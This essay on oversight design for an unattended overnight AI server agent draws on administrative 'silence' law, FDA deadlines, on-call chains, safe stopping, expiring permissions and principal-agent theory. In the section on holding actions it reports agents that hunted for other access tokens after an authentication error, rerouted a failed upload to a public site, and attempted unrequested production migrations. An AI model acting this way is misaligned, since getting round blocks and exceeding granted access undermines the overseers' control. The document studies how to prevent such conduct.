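But legislatures also use the default to put pressure on the authority. Spain's answers describe positive silence mainly as a guarantee for citizens when an authority fails in its duty to decide. A Spanish official who misses a deadline can face disciplinary action, and an office that wants to refuse an application must do so before the deadline. This pressure can't make an engineer respond while asleep. The Spanish answers attribute most missed deadlines to a shortage of staff and resources, which a default rule doesn't fix either.

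Negative silence is instead meant to give the applicant something to appeal against. France extended it to administrative appeals in general in 1900, so that people could take an unanswered complaint to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. Hernández Villalón (2026), in *El silencio administrativo y la inactividad administrativa*, argues that authorities now use silence to drop requests without answering them. France made positive silence its general principle in 2013, but she points to many exceptions and formalities that make it hard to rely on. Her evidence is statutes and court rulings, which don't show how often authorities use silence this way.

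In Spain, if an authority misses its deadline and its silence counts as approval, it can issue a late decision only to confirm the approval. If its silence counts as refusal, it can still decide either way. Treating silence as refusal therefore keeps the choice open, much as holding a request until morning does for the server agent.

### Testing a new drug and selling it

US law treats silence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as permission to test a new drug on people, but not as permission to sell it. The manufacturer must apply to the FDA before starting a trial. Under section 312.40 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". To sell the drug, the manufacturer needs an approval in effect under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the drug stays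 off the market if the FDA's decision is late.

A first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people whom doctors watch closely, and the FDA can halt it at any time, whereas a drug on sale can reach millions of patients before anyone notices a rare side effect. A trial also needs explicit approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, so it cannot start on the FDA's silence alone.

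Once the FDA has ordered a hold, its silence no longer counts as permission. The manufacturer may not start or resume the trial until the FDA says it can, however long that takes. The server agent should follow the same rule. If the engineer objects to a clean-up and the agent submits a corrected version, it should wait for her approval, even if her silence about the original request would have counted as permission.

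Positive silence once applied to sales as well. Under the 1938 version of the law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA intervened. In September 1960 an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, reached Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA. She found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each incomplete submission restarted the 60-day period. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require explicit approval.

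The old default depended on an attentive reviewer. If Kelsey had not responded for two months, the law would have allowed thalidomide to be sold across the United States. Her case also shows that an overseer can request more information to keep a bad default rule from taking effect, so such requests are harder to dismiss as mere delay.

### The silence procedure in diplomacy

Diplomats often adopt a text without meeting. Under the *silence procedure*, a chair sends the text to all members with a deadline, and it counts as adopted unless a member objects in time. NATO uses the procedure routinely. The Council of the European Union uses a version of it only for listed kinds of business, such as replies to written questions from members of the European Parliament.

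When the pandemic prevented the UN General Assembly from meeting in March 2020, its decision 74/544 allowed its president to circulate draft decisions for at least 72 hours. A draft was adopted unless a member state objected before the deadline. The Assembly adopted a resolution on solidarity against COVID-19 this way in early April, while a rival draft from Russia failed because several members objected.

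Silence is better evidence of consent here than on the servers. Each member state has diplomats whose job includes reading such texts, and the members have often negotiated the wording beforehand. A state that would lose from the text has a strong reason to read it and can block it alone.

A company could imitate this by announcing the agent's actions to several engineers, any of whom can object. In the earlier example, where 5% of announced actions are harmful, one engineer's silence lowered the probability of harm only to 3.7%. If n engineers review independently, each with review rate p and each objecting to a share d of the harmful actions she reviews, the chance that a harmful action draws no objection is:

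(1 − pd)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.9 as before, the silence of five engineers lowers the probability of harm to 1.1%. But each may read less because she expects the other four to read. If p falls to 0.05, the probability of harm after all five stay silent is 4.0%, which is higher than after the silence of one engineer who knows that nobody else is checking. This problem affects diplomats less because no state relies on its rivals to protect its interests.

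### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can also change how well officials review the applications they do answer. The most complete evidence comes from FDA decisions on whether manufacturers may sell new drugs. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, manufacturers have paid fees that help fund these reviews, and the FDA has committed to deciding most applications by a deadline. This was initially six months for priority drugs and twelve months for standard drugs, with the standard deadline shortened to ten months in 1997. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, but the agency risks losing fee income. The evidence is therefore about reviewers working under time pressure, and we can only infer from it how officials would act if their silence counted as approval.

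Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first study, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared the safety records, once on sale, of drugs approved in the two months before their deadline and drugs approved at other times. The odds that a manufacturer withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the near-deadline group. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very imprecise, and the 95% interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

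The FDA responded that the data contained errors, and Carpenter accepted some of the corrections. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported in July 2008 that, of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The March figures had been 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He published his data and a 151-page memo, and maintained that the conclusion held.

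The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. The difference between the percentages would rarely arise by chance if the drugs were otherwise alike. But the dispute over a handful of warnings was serious for the study, because if five of the 13 drugs were miscoded, the near-deadline rate would fall to 9% and chance could easily explain the difference.

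In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with more drugs and more statistical controls. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to receive it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate dropped sharply after the deadline. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For standard drugs, approvals in the tenth month became more frequent once the deadline moved to ten months. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when reviewers made their decisions.

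They then compared safety outcomes for 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, allowing for the disease, the year, the manufacturer's experience and how new the treatment was. Drugs approved within two months of the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common for these drugs.

The suspected cause of the safety problems is haste at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that this stage got too little time. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence was weaker that, among drugs reviewed under deadlines, those near the deadline went before a committee less often. Carpenter and colleagues did not directly test whether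 haste caused the safety problems.

The drugs may also have differed from the start. A drug with ambiguous safety data takes longer to review, so its review is more likely to be unfinished as the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to cause safety problems later, however carefully anyone reviews it. Statistical controls correct for this difference only if they account for what made the drug difficult to review.

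Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the later study omits obvious variables of this kind and contains several clear errors. With corrected data and further controls, they find that the relationship is "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 paper, so he had a stake in the dispute, as did Carpenter. The bunching of approvals is well established. The harm to safety is plausible but contested, and the published effect sizes are a poor basis for estimates.

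The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines don't account for the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, but patients who got an effective drug a year earlier benefited. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

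The company can check for the same bunching in its own log. If the engineer has 30 minutes to answer and half of her approvals arrive in the last two, the deadline is probably prompting them. The company could also plant tests so that she sees some early in the period and others late, then check whether she catches a smaller share of them as time runs out.

### Stopped clocks and defensive refusals

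There is far less evidence about the effects of deemed approval of permits than about those of drug review. Statutes and court cases show how authorities can avoid deemed approval without making a considered decision, but not how often they do.

The simplest way to avoid approval by default is to keep the period from starting. Under the Arizona banking statute *Failure to act on application as approval*, an application counts as approved if the responsible official doesn't act within 60 days of filing. But it doesn't count as filed until the official has received all the additional information he requires, and the section doesn't limit how often he can ask for more. He can also extend the period by giving notice of a hearing. Knowsley Council similarly puts an application on hold if it contains an error, and extends the period if someone objects and the matter goes to a hearing.

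Under section 401 of the US Clean Water Act, a state loses its power to impose water-quality conditions on a federally licensed project if it doesn't act on a request for certification within a year. For more than a decade, the owner of several dams on the Klamath River withdrew and resubmitted its request each year, by agreement with California and Oregon, so that the year never ran out. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the states had lost their power by going along with the arrangement.

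A state can instead meet the deadline by refusing a request, even if it hasn't finished examining the project. California's water board refused requests for two other dam projects while the state's environmental review was unfinished. It did so "without prejudice", which left the owners free to apply again. The same court accepted these refusals as real decisions in *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022).

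Refusing can also be easier for an official who is short of time. Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their study partly because a rejection before the deadline often just sends the work back to the manufacturer, and it puts the FDA's reputation at much less risk than a bad approval does.

The engineer on call could act the same way if silence means "proceed" and she has reviewed only six of the ten requests with a minute left before the deadline. If she refuses the other four unread, nothing runs without her consent, and the log contains ten answers although her review rate is only 0.6. If one of the four is the request to restart the database before its disk fills, refusing it loses the $1,750 that the restart was worth on average. This habit would show up in her record of refusing harmless requests, but not in a test that uses only planted harmful ones.

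A third answer, "need more time", would help the overseer if the company limits its use. She could press it once per request and choose a reason, as an authority may under the EU directive, but the extension should end while the action is still useful.

### Borrowing these rules for an overnight agent

The rule that the clock starts only when an application is complete also works well for requests from AI agents. A request to delete files, for example, could be required to list the files, give the date of the last backup, and state what will happen if the agent does nothing. In public administration, an official decides whether an application is complete, but at night nobody may be available to check an agent's request. If the agent checked its own request, it could start the clock with crucial facts missing. Separate software should check that each item is present, which it can do in seconds.

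Giving notice is even easier. When the agent sends a request to the engineer's phone, it should tell her what will happen if she doesn't reply and when, for example, that it will restart the database at 3:00 unless she refuses. People the action could harm need notice too. In Spain, third parties can challenge a permit granted by official silence just as they can an express one. The finance team can object to the deletion of its invoices only if it learns of it while someone can still stop or undo it.

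Reversal needs more adaptation. A Spanish authority can annul an approval granted by silence if the applicant lacked an essential requirement, but only through a formal procedure in which it hears the applicant. This protects people who have built something or opened a business relying on the permit. The server agent has no such interest, so the engineer should be able to reverse, for any reason, anything it did while she was silent.

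That right can change which default is best. A routine update was worth −$5 on average in the earlier example, with a benefit of $25, a 1% chance of harm and a loss of $3,000. Suppose the engineer catches 72% of harmful updates the next morning, and catching one that early cuts the loss to $500. The average loss from a harmful update is then 0.72 × $500 + 0.28 × $3,000 = $1,200, and the update is worth:

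0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $1,200 = about +$13

The agent should now proceed if she doesn't answer. A right to reverse is useless for a permanent deletion, so in that case the company should leave the default at "stop".

Other protections depend on institutions that the company lacks. Treating silence as a refusal is tolerable in planning law because the applicant can appeal to someone who can overturn the refusal. The server agent has no court to appeal to, so an unanswered request goes no further unless the company arranges for another person to see it.

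Applicants to a public authority are also identifiable people who often pay a fee, may face penalties for false statements, and have their own reasons to chase a late answer. An AI agent can file 200 requests a night without paying a fee or risking a penalty. A company that adopts positive silence therefore needs to limit how many actions can go ahead unanswered in one night, or a long absence could authorise all of them.

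The greatest difference is the length of the deadlines. A Spanish office usually has months, the FDA has 30 days to object to a trial, and diplomats at the UN had at least 72 hours. In that time a colleague can take over from someone who is ill or on holiday, so silence usually means that an organisation has failed to respond, whereas silence after a 20-minute deadline at 2:40 in the morning means only that one person did not wake up.

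## Waiting, passing the request on and stopping safely

When nobody answers a request at 2:40 in the morning, the engineer is most likely asleep, and the company can plan for that. Before the default rule applies, the agent can hold the action, get on with other work, remind the engineer and wake someone else. If nobody answers, it may also have to bring the servers to a *safe state*, in which they can be left unattended with little risk of further harm. The agent's permissions should expire if nobody renews them.

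### Holding one action and continuing the rest

The agent should hold the action it asked about and everything that depends on it. If it has asked whether it may delete a folder of old logs, it must also hold the update that needs the freed space, but it can keep restarting crashed programs on other servers. Suppose it sends the request after 80 of the night's 200 actions, and 15 of the remaining 120 depend on the answer. Holding only those 15 until morning lets the agent complete the other 105, which would also go undone if it stopped all work.

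Two actions depend on each other if one changes something that the other reads or changes, such as a file, a database or the free space on a disk. Software can detect many of these dependencies from the agent's plan, but it will miss some, such as when a finance program reads invoices from the log folder. If the request is for a severe action, the company may therefore prefer to suspend all changes to the affected server until someone answers.

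The agent must not treat another route to the same result as independent work. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking anyone. In another case Anthropic reports, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Both agents were trying to finish the job. A hold should therefore cover an effect, such as the deletion of certain files, and not only the command the agent first proposed.

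While it waits, the agent can prepare for either answer. It can make a fresh backup, download an update without installing it, or list the files that a deletion would remove. This shortens the work after an approval and gives the engineer better evidence when she wakes up. The agent should check the servers again before acting on a late approval, since its other work may have changed them.

### Setting the time limits

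How long to wait depends on how likely an answer still is and on what the delay costs. The company can estimate the likelihood from its own log, using only night-time requests. Suppose it sent 100 of them to the engineer, with these results:

| Minutes since the request | Answered by the end of the period | Chance of an answer in each further minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 40 | 8% |
| 5–10 | 52 | 4% |
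| 10–20 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 20–40 | 64 | 0.5% |
| 40–60 | 65 | 0.1% |

The last column counts only requests that were still open. Between 10 and 20 minutes, for example, the engineer answered 8 of the 48 open requests, or 17%, which is about 1.7% a minute. The log must include the 35 requests she hadn't answered after an hour. Without them, 62% of requests would appear to be answered within five minutes, and the company would conclude she is very responsive.

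Let λ be the chance of an answer in the next minute, v the amount by which an answer is worth more than the default, and k the cost of one minute's delay. Another minute of waiting is worthwhile if:

λ × v > k

Suppose a slow web server costs the company $2 a minute until the agent restarts it, and an answer is worth $150 more than the default. Waiting is worthwhile while λ, the chance of an answer in the next minute, is above 2/150, or 1.3%, so the limit is 20 minutes. At $5 a minute the limit falls to 10 minutes, and at 50 cents it rises to 40. The rule works when the chance of an answer keeps falling, as it does here. If the engineer always wakes at six, waiting may seem pointless at four but become worthwhile again later.

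The table doesn't apply when a delay does no harm until a particular moment. For the database whose disk fills at 3:10, the limit is still 3:00, which leaves five minutes for the restart and five to spare. A deletion that can wait until morning needs no limit overnight.

The company can also use the table to decide when to send a reminder. After five minutes the chance of an answer has halved, and the engineer has probably not noticed the notification, so a phone call may work better than a second notification. The company can test this by choosing at random which requests get a call after five minutes and which after ten. More reminders may not help, since clinicians became less likely to accept the same reminder each time it was repeated. With only 100 requests, the true response rate at 20 minutes could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%, rather than the 60% observed, so there is no point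 in setting these limits to the minute.

### The on-call chain

If the engineer doesn't respond, the request should go to a named backup. For the database, the agent could notify the engineer at 2:40, call her at 2:45, bring in the backup at 2:50, and apply the default at 3:00. The engineer's request stays open after 2:50, so either of them can decide. If they disagree, the refusal should take precedence while the action is still on hold.

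Suppose the engineer answers by 3:00 with probability 0.6 and the backup, who has only ten minutes, with probability 0.5. If their chances are independent, the share of requests that nobody answers is:

(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

That is 20%, or two of the ten requests the company sends each night. But the same things often keep both people from answering. Suppose that one night in ten is a holiday on which each of them answers with probability only 0.1. To keep their averages at 0.6 and 0.5, they must answer with probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.54 on ordinary nights. The unanswered share is then 16% on ordinary nights and 81% on holidays:

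0.9 × 0.157 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.222

The average share of unanswered requests has risen only from 20% to 22%, which the company could easily overlook, but on a holiday the on-call chain hardly works. A stronger link between the engineer's and the backup's failures to respond would leave more requests unanswered. If whatever keeps the engineer from responding always stops the backup too, 40% of requests go unanswered and the backup adds nothing.

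The company should therefore measure the backup's response rate on the requests that the engineer missed. In the holiday example, the backup answers 44% of those, compared with 50% overall. The company should also look for reasons other than holidays that both people might miss a request, such as a shared paging service or a large outage that keeps them both busy.

Adding a third colleague helps less if they take the same holidays as the others. If this colleague also answers half the time, the share of requests that go unanswered falls to 14%, compared with 10% if all three responded independently. If the third colleague instead works in a country with different holidays and answers half the time all year round, the share falls to 11%.

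Finding out in advance that nobody is available causes less disruption still. The agent could ask both engineers at ten in the evening to confirm that they are on call. If neither does, the company can restrict the agent that night to work that needs no answer, before it starts anything risky. An engineer who confirms at ten may still not answer at three.

### When stopping does harm

An agent that has asked about an action but not yet taken it can usually leave it undone. Stopping is more dangerous when the agent is partway through a task such as a database migration, which changes how a database stores its records. Agents do attempt migrations without being told to. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts on a production database, one that a live service depends on.

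Suppose the company runs an online shop, and the agent is moving 10 million customer addresses from an old table to a new one. It copies the addresses, switches the shop's programs to the new table one after another, and finally deletes the old table. What happens if it stops depends on when:

| Where the agent stops | Condition of the shop |
|---|---|
| Before copying | Nothing has changed |
| Halfway through copying | The shop still works from the old table, and the unfinished copy goes out of date |
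| After switching some programs | Some programs use the old table and others use the new one |
| After switching all of them | The shop works from the new table, and the old one is a fallback |
| After deleting the old table | The shop works if the copy was correct, with no quick way back |

The third row is the one to avoid. If a customer corrects her address in a program that uses the new table, the shipping program may still send her parcel to the old address. If two customers a minute change their address and the agent stops there at 3:00, 600 customers will have conflicting records by 8:00, compared with about eight if the agent takes another four minutes to finish switching. In this case, stopping by default would do far more harm than letting the agent finish.

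Many databases can protect smaller changes by grouping them in a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops running partway through, the database automatically undoes the unfinished transaction. Large migrations often run in separate batches because a single long transaction would block other users. Some databases can't include changes to a table's structure in a transaction, and a database can't undo a change to a program outside it.

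The agent should therefore ask at a safe state, and the approval should cover everything up to the next one. Here it asks before it switches the first program. After that it finishes the switch or undoes it, without stopping to ask again. A fresh request in the middle would put the shop at the mercy of a sleeping engineer. Before it starts, the agent also needs enough time to finish or to go back:

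latest start = end of permission − longest time for the work − longest time to undo it

If the agent's permission ends at 6:00 and the switch takes at most 10 minutes to make and 15 to undo, the agent may not start it after 5:35.

The agent must still stop when told to. An engineer who sees that the copy is corrupt must be able to interrupt the switch immediately, and the company needs a way to clean up afterwards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it in a safe state. The Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities and practice in AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the controls for stopping an agent operate outside its own reasoning, where it can't tamper with them. It also holds that whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing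 its effects. Before the switch, the company could write and test the commands to undo it, and store them where the on-call engineer can run them with the agent turned off.

There are also intermediate steps between letting an agent continue and shutting it down. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch for critical cases. They also cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse each group as a unit. This would suit the server agent, provided that each group begins and ends in a safe state. If a group ends with only half the shop's programs switched, undoing the next group just returns the shop to that half-switched state.

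### Letting permissions run out

Much of what the agent does at night depends on standing permissions, such as permission to restart crashed programs without asking. Such a permission may have been sensible when the engineer gave it and someone read the results each morning. If she goes away for two weeks and nobody takes over, the agent carries out 2,800 unreviewed actions, 28 of them harmful. If permissions lapse after three nights without renewal, it carries out 600, 6 of them harmful.

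Computer scientists have long used expiring permissions to deal with machines that stop responding. In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed *leases*, which let a computer keep its own copy of a file for a limited time. If that computer crashes, the others have to wait only until its lease runs out to change the file. An AI system's permission can likewise expire without any action from an overseer who has stopped responding.

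Cutting off access abruptly can cause the damage described above. If the agent's password stops working at 6:00 in the middle of the switch, the agent can neither finish nor go back. The company can avoid this by barring the agent from starting anything new after 5:30 but letting it keep the access it needs to finish or undo existing work until 6:00. Software outside the agent should enforce both limits. The expiry must also apply to any background jobs and further agents that the agent has started. Bengio and colleagues list the safe retirement of agents, including revoking their credentials and ending their background tasks, among the subjects that still need study.

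How long a permission should last depends on how fast harm could build up. Permission to restart programs might last a month, while permission to change network rules might end with the task. Shorter periods mean more renewals, and an engineer who renews twenty permissions every Monday with a single tap is again approving them without review. A few renewals, each with a short record of what the agent did under that permission, would be better.

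### Developers' rules for unattended agents

The companies that build AI models have written some of these steps into their rules. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that agents should act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant under contract, who may act only where the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs. Under a companion principle, the agent should prefer reversible approaches, keep disruption small, and disclose any irreversible actions.

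The September 2025 text also required every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop all activity unless the user explicitly renews the scope. Permission for the agent's whole task therefore expires by default, which protects against an agent that everyone has forgotten. The timer alone doesn't ensure that the agent stops in a safe state.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which covers the company's announcements up to mid-November, lists no later revision. The October version adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and makes the control of side effects a user-level principle. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator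 thezvi, explains that this was previously a root-level principle, which no user could override. Users can now explicitly set it aside, though this may change little in practice because they could already authorise side effects. The new version also includes an instruction that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the work, which is directly relevant to an agent with one action on hold.

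A company can't rely on the document alone. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text. A company that wants a shutdown timer should build one into the software that runs the agent, rather than depend on the model to track the time or on OpenAI to leave the wording unchanged.

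Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that stopping for human input can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It wants Claude to look for reasonable ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to put a question to someone or making its choices clear and easy to reverse, and to keep working productively in the meantime. Anthropic also asks for special caution about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. If Claude notices that no human is aware that a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek someone's attention before it continues.

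This is close to the sequence described above, but without any numbers. Claude has to judge how long to wait and whether anyone is still following the work, and it may have poor evidence for both. With a dated permission, the model doesn't have to guess.

Some products build the rule into the software instead. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites. On an email site, for example, Operator required active supervision and paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Bengio and colleagues describe watch mode as one of three levels of control, between confirming single actions and refusing high-risk tasks. OpenAI closed Operator later that year but kept watch mode in its successor, ChatGPT agent. The rule makes sense for online shopping, where a pause does little harm, but it would keep the server agent idle all night. Even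 in the daytime, a user can stay on the page without following what the agent does.

Claude Code's auto mode also stops the agent and asks a person if its classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session. When the agent runs without an interface, nobody can answer, so the software ends the process. Anthropic gave the same limits when it made auto mode the default in August 2026, and added that Claude Code goes back to manual approvals once either limit is reached.

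How often the server agent would reach these limits depends on its instructions. At the error rates Anthropic measured, the classifier would block two or three actions a night, and three blocks in a row would be very rare. On the ambiguous prompts that Ji and colleagues wrote, it blocked about 32% of the harmless actions it checked. If every action had that chance of being blocked, independently of the others, three blocks in a row would occur after about 44 actions on average, less than two hours into the night. Blocks probably cluster, since an agent tends to try something similar after a block, so it could reach the limit sooner.

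Ending the process stops an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but it is a poor fallback for server maintenance because it can happen at any point, whether the agent has just checked a log or is halfway through switching the shop to a new table. A company that runs such an agent without an interface should have other software that detects the termination, pages the engineer and, where necessary, runs prepared commands to undo unfinished work.

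### Cars, trains and aircraft

Engineers have designed machines to cope with unresponsive operators for more than a century, and today's rules for such machines are much more specific than the rules for AI agents. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. In the basic version, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane.

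The ten seconds are enough for most drivers, but not all. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, mostly in simulators, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but many of those drivers faced an urgent hazard. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over without any urgency, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed around the average would begin the manoeuvre before many drivers had taken over. These times also measure only how long drivers took to take the controls, and they may need longer to understand the traffic.

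The car has to check whether the driver is available before it makes a takeover request. It monitors signs such as eye closure, head movement and use of the controls, and warns a driver who appears unavailable. The evening check-in for the two engineers also checks availability in advance, but the company can't expect them to confirm that they are awake every half-minute throughout the night.

Railways have required such proof from drivers for decades. Under the German system, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, a warning sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the emergency brake engages 2.5 seconds after that. This reliably detects a driver who has collapsed, but working the pedal is weaker evidence of attention, because a tired driver can do it out of habit, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill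 in their logs.

Simpler devices can also fail to detect that a driver is unconscious. In January 2003, the driver of a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack. The train's brakes were supposed to apply if he stopped pressing a pedal correctly, but the official inquiry found that the weight of his legs could hold the pedal in place. The train left the rails on a curve and seven people died, including the driver. A guard on board could have applied an emergency brake but didn't. The pedal had falsely signalled that the driver was present, so the guard, who was the backup, had no alarm to respond to.

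An aircraft can't just stop, so its fallback system has to land it. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects signs that the pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and shuts down the engine. Its first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and according to the operator they chose to leave the system in control. Autoland still broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated.

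One landing can't establish a success rate, but it does show a useful feature of the system, which acted on a sign that the pilots might be unable to respond and still let them take back control. A fallback can start early if a person who turns out to be present can cancel it with little disruption. Likewise, the agent could prepare to undo a migration, as long as the engineer can cancel that when she wakes up.

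A safe state is harder to identify for the server agent than for a car. A stationary car in a motorway lane is still in some danger, but it is nearly always safer than a moving one with nobody in control, and its speed shows whether it has stopped. The server agent has no single measurement that shows whether it can safely stop. Customers keep placing orders, disks keep filling, and other programs may rely on something the agent changed an hour ago. Its last safe state may no longer be safe, and it cannot take back an email it has sent.

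The aircraft is the closer comparison, because before takeoff the crew has to plan where it could land. Aviation rules limit how many minutes an airliner with two engines may be from a suitable airport when flying on one engine. The standard limit was 60 minutes for a long time, and airlines need special approval to exceed it. A company could set a similar limit by requiring that its agent always be within 30 minutes of a point where it can leave the servers until morning. The address migration would meet this limit if the agent switched the shop's programs quickly. A task that can't meet it should wait for the day shift, when someone is there to see it through.

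## When the agent's interests differ from the principal's

The default rules were written for a server agent that shares the company's aims, so that any harmful request it makes is an honest mistake. But the agent's developer may have trained it to finish as many tasks as possible, while the company would rather leave some undone. An overseer who approves everything unread then lets through actions that serve the agent's objective against the company's interests. Economists have long studied the same problem in firms, where managers approve proposals from better-informed employees.

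### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a manager can keep *formal authority*, the right to decide, while her subordinate has *real authority*, or effective control.

In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first. One project would give the principal her highest profit, B, and one would give the agent his highest private benefit, b. Some projects are so bad that neither would pick a project at random, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. Each then tries to learn what the projects are worth. The principal spends time and effort g(E) to succeed with probability E, and the agent spends his own to succeed with probability e. E is a probability here, not an average as in the off-switch game. It is much like the review rate p, except that the principal chooses it.

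*Congruence*, written a, is the degree to which the agent's preferred project also serves the principal. That project gives her aB on average. In the simplest version, a is the probability that both prefer the same project, and when they differ, the agent's favourite is worth nothing to her. Her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)

If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and gets B. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his favourite, she approves it, and she gets aB on average. If neither learns them, nothing happens.

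In this model, it is rational for an uninformed principal to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, which is worth aB on average. Refusing gives her zero, and picking a project herself risks a very bad one.

In the model, the principal's attention also depends on how much she gains from it. Without information of her own she can expect eaB, so learning the payoffs gains her (1 − ea)B. This gain is smaller when the agent is more congruent.

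Suppose that B and b are both 1, the principal's cost is E² and the agent's is half of e². (In the paper, certainty is infinitely expensive, but these simpler costs give the same pattern.) The principal raises E until the cost of a little more attention equals the gain, which gives 2E = 1 − ea. The agent's work matters only when she is uninformed, so he chooses e = 1 − E. Together these give:

E = (1 − a)/(2 − a)

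| Congruence (a) | Attention she chooses (E) | Agent's effort (e) | Her payoff | Her payoff if she could commit never to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Her attention falls from 33% at a = 0.5 to 9% at a = 0.9. An engineer who trusts the server agent may stop reading its requests for the same reason, and she loses little if her trust is justified.

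Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, also treat inattention as a choice. They simulated a manager who is penalized for the information her decisions depend on, so treating every report alike carries no penalty. In the one-round version, the penalty led to simpler wage rules that earned the manager less and left the employees better off.

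### Whether inattention buys effort from an AI

The last column of the table shows that at a = 0.5 the principal's payoff would rise from 0.44 to 0.50 if she could commit never to look, because an agent who knows that nobody will overrule him works harder on his proposals. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its managers have more subordinates than they can properly supervise. Being overloaded makes a manager's promise not to interfere believable, whereas she could easily break a promise to stay away from the office.

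A lasting relationship can also make the promise believable. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) studied bosses who keep the right to decide but let subordinates have their way. Orzach and Quist (2024) explain in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* that such an arrangement can rest on a relational contract, a promise that people keep because they will deal with each other again. In the example with a = 0.5, a boss who secretly looks once gains 0.06 in that round. If the agent finds out and never trusts her again, she loses nearly 0.06 in every later round. She should keep the promise if she values the next round at least 53% as much as the present one.

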